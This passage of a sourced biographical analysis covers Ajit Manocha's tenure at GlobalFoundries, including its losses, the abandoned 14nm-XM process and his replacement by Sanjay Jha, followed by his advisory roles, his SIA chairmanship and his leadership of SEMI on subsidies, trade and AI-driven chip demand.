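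By Gartner's figures, GlobalFoundries kept second place in 2013, with revenue of $4.55 billion. It fell to third in 2014, when its revenue slipped to $4.40 billion although the market grew 16 percent. Gartner's *Worldwide Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew 16.1 Percent in 2014* (2015) attributes UMC's return to second place to its progress at 28 nm. Manocha had left in the first week of 2014, but foundries win orders long before they ship the chips, so some of the weakness may date from his time. GlobalFoundries was second again in 2015, with 9.6 percent of the market to UMC's 9.3 percent, according to Gartner's *Worldwide Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew 4 Percent in 2015* (2016).

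### The losses

GlobalFoundries lost money in 2009 and 2010, according to a Mubadala prospectus quoted in The National's *UAE investment arm Mubadala in Dh60bn push*. Manocha took over midway through 2011. Mubadala's chief operating officer acknowledged in The National's *'Paper losses' belie profitable operations* that the company did worse that year.

Mubadala's share of the loss from its semiconductor business, which was almost entirely GlobalFoundries, fell from about $980 million in 2011 to $600 million in 2012. The $703 million from AMD was larger than this whole reduction. The comparison is imperfect because the 2011 figure excludes AMD's share of the loss as a minority shareholder, but the underlying business probably improved little, if at all, under Manocha.

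The favourable explanation is that a company has to pay for new factories before they earn much. The semiconductor business recorded about $1.5 billion in depreciation on its buildings, machines and other assets in 2012, more than twice its reported loss. Fab 8 in New York had only just opened. In late 2012 Ajami said he expected GlobalFoundries to make a profit in 2015, and that 2012 was the first year to prove its strategy right.

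But this explanation holds only if the new factories eventually fill up with profitable orders. GlobalFoundries was still losing money when it sold shares to the public in 2021. SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO* puts Mubadala's total losses on the company at more than $22.4 billion and calls it an "endless money pit". That total covers more than a decade and several chief executives, so it is a poor measure of Manocha's own performance, but it suggests that the problem was larger than the 32 nm process.

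### 14nm-XM and the Samsung licence

In September 2012 GlobalFoundries announced 14nm-XM, a process that was supposed to help it catch up with the leaders. It used FinFETs, transistors in which the silicon stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. The gate controls the current better than in a flat transistor, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. To save time, the company planned to combine the new transistors with wiring from its 20 nm process.

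DV Hardware reported that 14nm-XM was due in 2014, so soon after the 20 nm process that 20 nm would have a very short life. GlobalFoundries (2013) said in February that it expected a 14nm-XM processor to be more than twice as energy-efficient as a similar 28 nm one and to take up half the area. Those figures came from simulations based on data from the process, and did not show that the company could make the chip with an acceptable yield.

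GlobalFoundries never brought 14nm-XM into volume production. In April 2014, three months after Manocha left, it licensed Samsung's 14 nm process instead. Thomas Caulfield, the new manager of Fab 8, had to convert the plant from 28 nm production to the Samsung process, according to Electronic Design's *GlobalFoundries Replaces Chief Executive, Who May Not Go Far* (2018).

The licence let Samsung and GlobalFoundries make chips from the same design, so customers had a second supplier if one had trouble. It was also an admission that GlobalFoundries' own process, 14nm-XM, was not good enough or would not be ready soon enough. Manocha had promoted 14nm-XM as chief executive and shares responsibility for its failure. The company decided to replace it under his successor, although talks with Samsung may have begun earlier.

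### Why Sanjay Jha replaced him

On 6 January 2014 GlobalFoundries named Sanjay Jha chief executive and said that Manocha would return to advising its shareholder and help with the transition (GlobalFoundries, 2014). Ajami credited Manocha with an "instrumental role" in making GlobalFoundries the world's second-largest foundry. Manocha said he was leaving the company "in a position of strength". Neither Ajami nor Manocha gave a reason for the change.

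Jha's background suggests that the owner wanted a different kind of executive to find customers after Manocha had fixed its manufacturing problems. Manocha's experience was in running factories, which suited a company whose most urgent problem was yield. By 2014 the company also needed large customers for Fab 8, and phone chips were a growing market. Jha had been chief operating officer of Qualcomm, a fabless company, and then chief executive of the phone maker Motorola Mobility. Ajami specifically mentioned his experience as a foundry customer. Days before the announcement, Al Arabiya's *Abu Dhabi's ATIC to invest up to $10bn in U.S. chip plant* (2014) reported that Mubadala had committed another $9–10 billion to expanding Fab 8.

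A less favourable reading is that the owner was disappointed. After two and a half years under Manocha, GlobalFoundries was still unprofitable, sales had stopped growing in 2013, and its 14 nm process was close to being abandoned. His return to an advisory role doesn't show that he left by choice, because Grose also became an adviser in 2011, and the press described Grose as fired.

Both readings could be partly true, but the favourable one better explains the choice of Jha. The losses alone are weak evidence that the owner was dissatisfied with Manocha in particular, since it had expected them to continue until 2015. Jha did not solve the problem either, and in March 2018 GlobalFoundries replaced him with Caulfield, another executive with a manufacturing background.

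## SEMI, government advice and honours

### Advising the White House

While he ran GlobalFoundries, Manocha advised the US government on manufacturing. SEMI's list of his career highlights includes the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership (AMP) and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts whom the president appoints. White House documents show that he belonged to an AMP committee that worked under PCAST, but not to PCAST itself.

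President Obama created the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership (AMP) in 2011 to get companies, universities and government working together on manufacturing. Its first steering committee reported in July 2012, and a second, AMP2.0, worked from September 2013 to September 2014. The White House's *President Obama Launches Advanced Manufacturing Partnership Steering Committee “2.0”* names Manocha as one of the second committee's 19 members and describes the committee as a working group under PCAST. Andrew Liveris, head of Dow Chemical, and Rafael Reif, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-chaired the committee.

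PCAST's *Presidents Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Accomplishments* (2017) lists all 25 people who served on the council under Obama, and Manocha isn't one of them. PCAST's *Advanced Manufacturing Partnership 2.0* (2014), a set of slides for a council meeting, marks only one member of the steering committee, Shirley Ann Jackson, as a PCAST member. It is fair to say Manocha advised PCAST, since the council reviewed and adopted his committee's work. He may also have contributed to its January 2017 report on semiconductors, but that would not have made him a member either.

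The committee made 12 recommendations in PCAST's *Accelerating U.S. Advanced Manufacturing* (2014). It wanted a national strategy for new manufacturing technologies and tried out the idea on three of them: factory sensors and controls, digital manufacturing, and advanced materials. It also proposed research centres for early-stage ideas and test sites where smaller companies could try new equipment before buying it. These would complement the manufacturing innovation institutes, shared research centres that the first committee had called for. By then the government had launched four of these institutes, each with $50–70 million of federal money over five years.

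To attract workers, the committee proposed a national campaign to improve the image of manufacturing, skill certificates that employers across the country would recognise, and federal support for online training. It also tested an apprenticeship programme with three large employers and two colleges.

The most expensive proposal was a public-private fund of $5–10 billion to help companies build the first factories for new technologies. It would lend half the cost of projects worth at least $40 million. These loans would have mattered to a small manufacturer but not much to GlobalFoundries, because the whole fund was about the size of Mubadala's latest commitment to Fab 8. Manocha's committee studied American manufacturing in general, and little of its advice was specific to chips.

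The committee presented its report to Obama on 27 October 2014 (Pritzker and Zients, 2014, *Accelerating Advanced Manufacturing in America*). By then Manocha was a senior adviser to GlobalFoundries. The company had co-hosted one of the committee's five regional workshops, in Troy, New York, and three of its employees had joined the working teams. It's unclear which recommendations, if any, came from Manocha.

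### Chairman of SIA

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2012) announced on 29 November 2012 that its board had elected Manocha chairman for 2013. He was probably vice chairman in 2012. SEMI's announcement of his appointment says that he held both offices while at GlobalFoundries but doesn't give years, and SIA seems to have promoted its vice chairmen after one year. For example, Rich Beyer of Freescale was vice chairman for 2011 (TechZone360, *ADI's Stata is Semiconductor Industry Association's New Chairman*) and became chairman for 2012 (Semiconductor Digest, *Freescale Semiconductor CEO takes SIA lead*, 2011).

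The chairman of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is a serving executive from a member company, while a full-time president runs the staff. *SIA’s 2013 Policy Roadmap Strengthens U.S. Semiconductor Industry, Boosts American Innovation* lists the association's aims for Manocha's year as chairman, including duty-free trade in more kinds of advanced chips and federal money for university research. The industry already held these positions, so they are weak evidence of his own priorities.

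### Appointment to SEMI

SEMI announced on 21 February 2017 that Manocha would succeed Denny McGuirk as president and chief executive on 1 March. McGuirk had said the previous October that he intended to retire. Y.H. Lee, who chaired SEMI's board, said Manocha understood how the parts of the supply chain depended on one another. Lee cited Manocha's career from etching research to GlobalFoundries and called him "the ideal choice" to carry out SEMI 2020, the association's existing plan. McGuirk added that Manocha had long been active in SEMI.

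Manocha said artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles and connected devices gave SEMI "a much broader scope" to promote collaboration. He and the board therefore expected the association to look beyond its traditional members. Not all of the expansion that followed was his idea.

Electronic Design's *SEMI appoints Ajit Manocha president and CEO* lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Delhi and a master's in physical chemistry from Kansas State University for him. This announcement is better evidence than the Wikipedia entry because SEMI would normally have checked such details with its new chief executive. The 3D InCites interview, which places all his studies in India, is probably wrong about the master's degree.

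### What changed at SEMI

SEMI has grown considerably under Manocha. In December 2020, SEMI (2020) reported that it had more than 2,400 member companies and connected 1.3 million professionals. It now reports more than 4,000 companies and 1.5 million professionals. Companies increased by about two-thirds and professionals by only 15 percent, which suggests that many of the new members are small. These are SEMI's own counts. The chip industry was also booming for much of the period, so an association of its suppliers would probably have grown under another leader too.

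The membership also became more varied, and by 2020 SEMI had groups for fab owners and for companies that make chip design software, flexible electronics and sensors. SEMI credits Manocha with this expansion and with setting up a Board of Industry Leaders to bring the wider electronics supply chain into its decisions. The board's leaders, however, come from SEMI's traditional base. SEMI lists Jon Kemp of Qnity, which makes chip materials, as chairman and Tristan Holtam of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, as vice chairman.

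SEMI's workforce programmes include an online training platform called SEMI University, a network that connects students and adults with apprenticeships, and VetWorks, which helps people leaving the armed forces find jobs in the industry. AMP2.0 had also worked in these three areas. Manocha may have brought some of these ideas with him, although they are common responses to a shortage of workers. SEMI doesn't say how many people have found jobs through the programmes, which would be the best measure of their success. SEMI also wants the US government to raise the limits on visas for highly skilled workers, because training Americans would not fill every vacancy soon.

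In November 2022 SEMI launched the Semiconductor Climate Consortium, with more than 60 founding members, to coordinate how the industry measures and reduces its greenhouse gas emissions. An association is well placed to do this because much of a chipmaker's footprint comes from its suppliers and the electricity its products use, which one company can't easily change. But companies can join without cutting their emissions, so the consortium's size is not evidence that it has worked.

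When governments closed workplaces in early 2020, they exempted businesses they considered essential. SEMI says its lobbying programme "moved quickly" to help get this status for the chip industry. Fabs are particularly vulnerable to a shutdown because wafers spend months in production and the equipment is slow to restart. Many fabs stayed open, but SIA and individual chipmakers were asking for the same exemption, and governments had their own reasons to keep chip production going. SEMI probably helped, but it's hard to say whether any government would have decided differently without it.

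The best outside support for SEMI's account comes from VLSIresearch, a market research firm that is now part of TechInsights. In December 2019 it named Manocha an "All Star of the Semiconductor Industry" for restructuring SEMI to represent a wider supply chain, according to SVEC. The award shows that an informed observer approved of the change, but it isn't evidence of what the individual programmes achieved. VLSIresearch was also not disinterested, because it covered the equipment makers that are among SEMI's most important members.

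### Subsidies, tariffs and export controls

SEMI supported the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing in the United States, and then helped its members apply for the money. The law also created a tax credit, Section 48D, for companies that build factories for chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit was originally 25 percent of the cost of eligible buildings and equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025.

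Congress left the CHIPS Act's deadline for the tax credit unchanged, so companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. SEMI brought its members' tax specialists to Washington that year to ask Congress for an extension. Read describes the visit in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*. The credit brings SEMI's members orders from new fabs and also lowers the cost of their own equipment factories.

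The main argument for an extension is that a fab takes years to plan and costs more to build in the United States than in Asia, so companies need to know well in advance what support they will get. The main argument against it is that the government also pays for factories that companies would have built anyway. This is a bigger problem during a boom, when high demand already gives chipmakers a reason to expand.

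SEMI has generally wanted freer trade, as SIA did when Manocha chaired it. SEMI opposed the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods from 2018. American equipment makers import many of their parts, so a tariff can raise the price of a machine built in California. A tariff on imported machines also makes an American fab more expensive to build, which partly cancels out its construction subsidies. Some suppliers with American factories could still gain if tariffs made their foreign competitors' products more expensive.

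Export controls are more divisive. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. SEMI calls such rules "export control barriers" and says it helps members navigate them. When Manocha received an award in December 2020, partly for SEMI's work on trade tensions, he said only that the association was addressing the industry's "most pressing concerns and opportunities".

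Supporters of tighter controls argue that advanced chips are useful for weapons, surveillance and military AI, and that chipmaking machines are the best thing to restrict. One machine can help make millions of chips over many years, and China has found the most advanced machines hard to copy. Supporters consider the added security worth the lost sales. They also say that gaps in the rules have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment.

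Equipment makers reply that if only one country restricts sales, competitors elsewhere will supply the same machines. China then loses little, while the restricted companies lose money that would have paid for research. This argument strongly supports coordinating controls with Japan and the Netherlands, which also have important equipment makers, but it is weaker against controls that all three countries adopt. How quickly China could develop replacements is a harder question, because controls also give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from local suppliers.

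SEMI knows a lot about what controls cost its members, and governments should take its evidence on those costs seriously. But it has no comparable expertise on military risk, and it has a financial interest in the outcome.

### AI and the trillion-dollar industry

Manocha's recent statements about AI mostly concern demand for chips. In July 2026 he said that AI was "accelerating demand for more powerful and efficient chips" and so increasing investment in equipment. SEMI forecast at the time that equipment sales would grow by 23.2 percent in 2026 and reach $229.5 billion in 2028, according to *Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges, Creating New Opportunities for India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026). The forecast for 2026 may prove too low, since SEMI reported in December that third-quarter sales were 45 percent higher than a year earlier.

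In October, at SEMICON West, SEMI's trade show in San Francisco, Manocha said that the chip industry had reached $1 trillion in revenue several years earlier than forecast. He expected AI and quantum computing to drive further growth. Liu's interview is inconsistent about his revenue forecast for 2035, giving $2 trillion in the text and $3 trillion in the headline.

The forecast was probably $3 trillion. The headline of a Korean report from the same show, *SEMI “반도체 1조달러 돌파, 2035년 3조달러 간다”* (이, 2026), also gives $3 trillion by 2035 and attributes the figure to SEMI. The report quotes Joe Stockunas, the head of SEMI's American operations, as saying that revenue had grown almost fourfold from $400 billion in 2019, based on forecasts for the end of 2026. That implies annual revenue of nearly $1.6 trillion. Reaching $2 trillion in 2035 would then take growth of only about 2.5 percent a year,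 which would be an oddly pessimistic forecast to make at a celebration. Reaching $3 trillion would take about 7 percent a year.

The $2 trillion in Liu's text could be a mistake, or Manocha could have meant it as a level the industry would easily reach. Either way, these are sales forecasts and don't show what he thinks about AI safety.

### Honours

Manocha received his first major industry award in 2012, while he was at GlobalFoundries. It was the Akira Inoue Award for environment, health and safety, given by SEMI, the association he would later lead.

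In 2020 the Silicon Valley Engineering Council, a group of engineering societies, inducted Manocha into its Hall of Fame. The council cited his patents, his manufacturing career, and his expansion of SEMI and its programmes on workforce development and diversity. The case for his induction also included the exaggerated claim about reactive ion etching.

VLSIresearch added him to its Semiconductor Industry Hall of Fame that December, mainly for leading SEMI during trade tensions and the pandemic. The year was almost certainly 2020, although SEMI's 2023 biography and the first line of the original announcement give 2021. SEMI published the announcement on 21 December 2020, and the text describes his induction by the Silicon Valley council as "earlier this year". The 2023 biography lists no later honours.

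Dan Hutcheson, the head of VLSIresearch, also praised Manocha for "his role in establishing the fabless-foundry model". SEMI credits Manocha with overseeing AT&T's manufacturing joint venture with Cirrus Logic, a chip designer, and the creation of SSMC, Philips' joint foundry with TSMC. He later ran GlobalFoundries, which gave fabless companies another large supplier.

But TSMC had opened as a pure-play foundry in 1987, when Manocha was still at Bell Labs, and companies were already designing chips without owning fabs. SSMC and the joint venture with Cirrus Logic came in the following decade. It would be more accurate to say he helped the model spread, particularly among integrated manufacturers that had previously made chips mainly for themselves.
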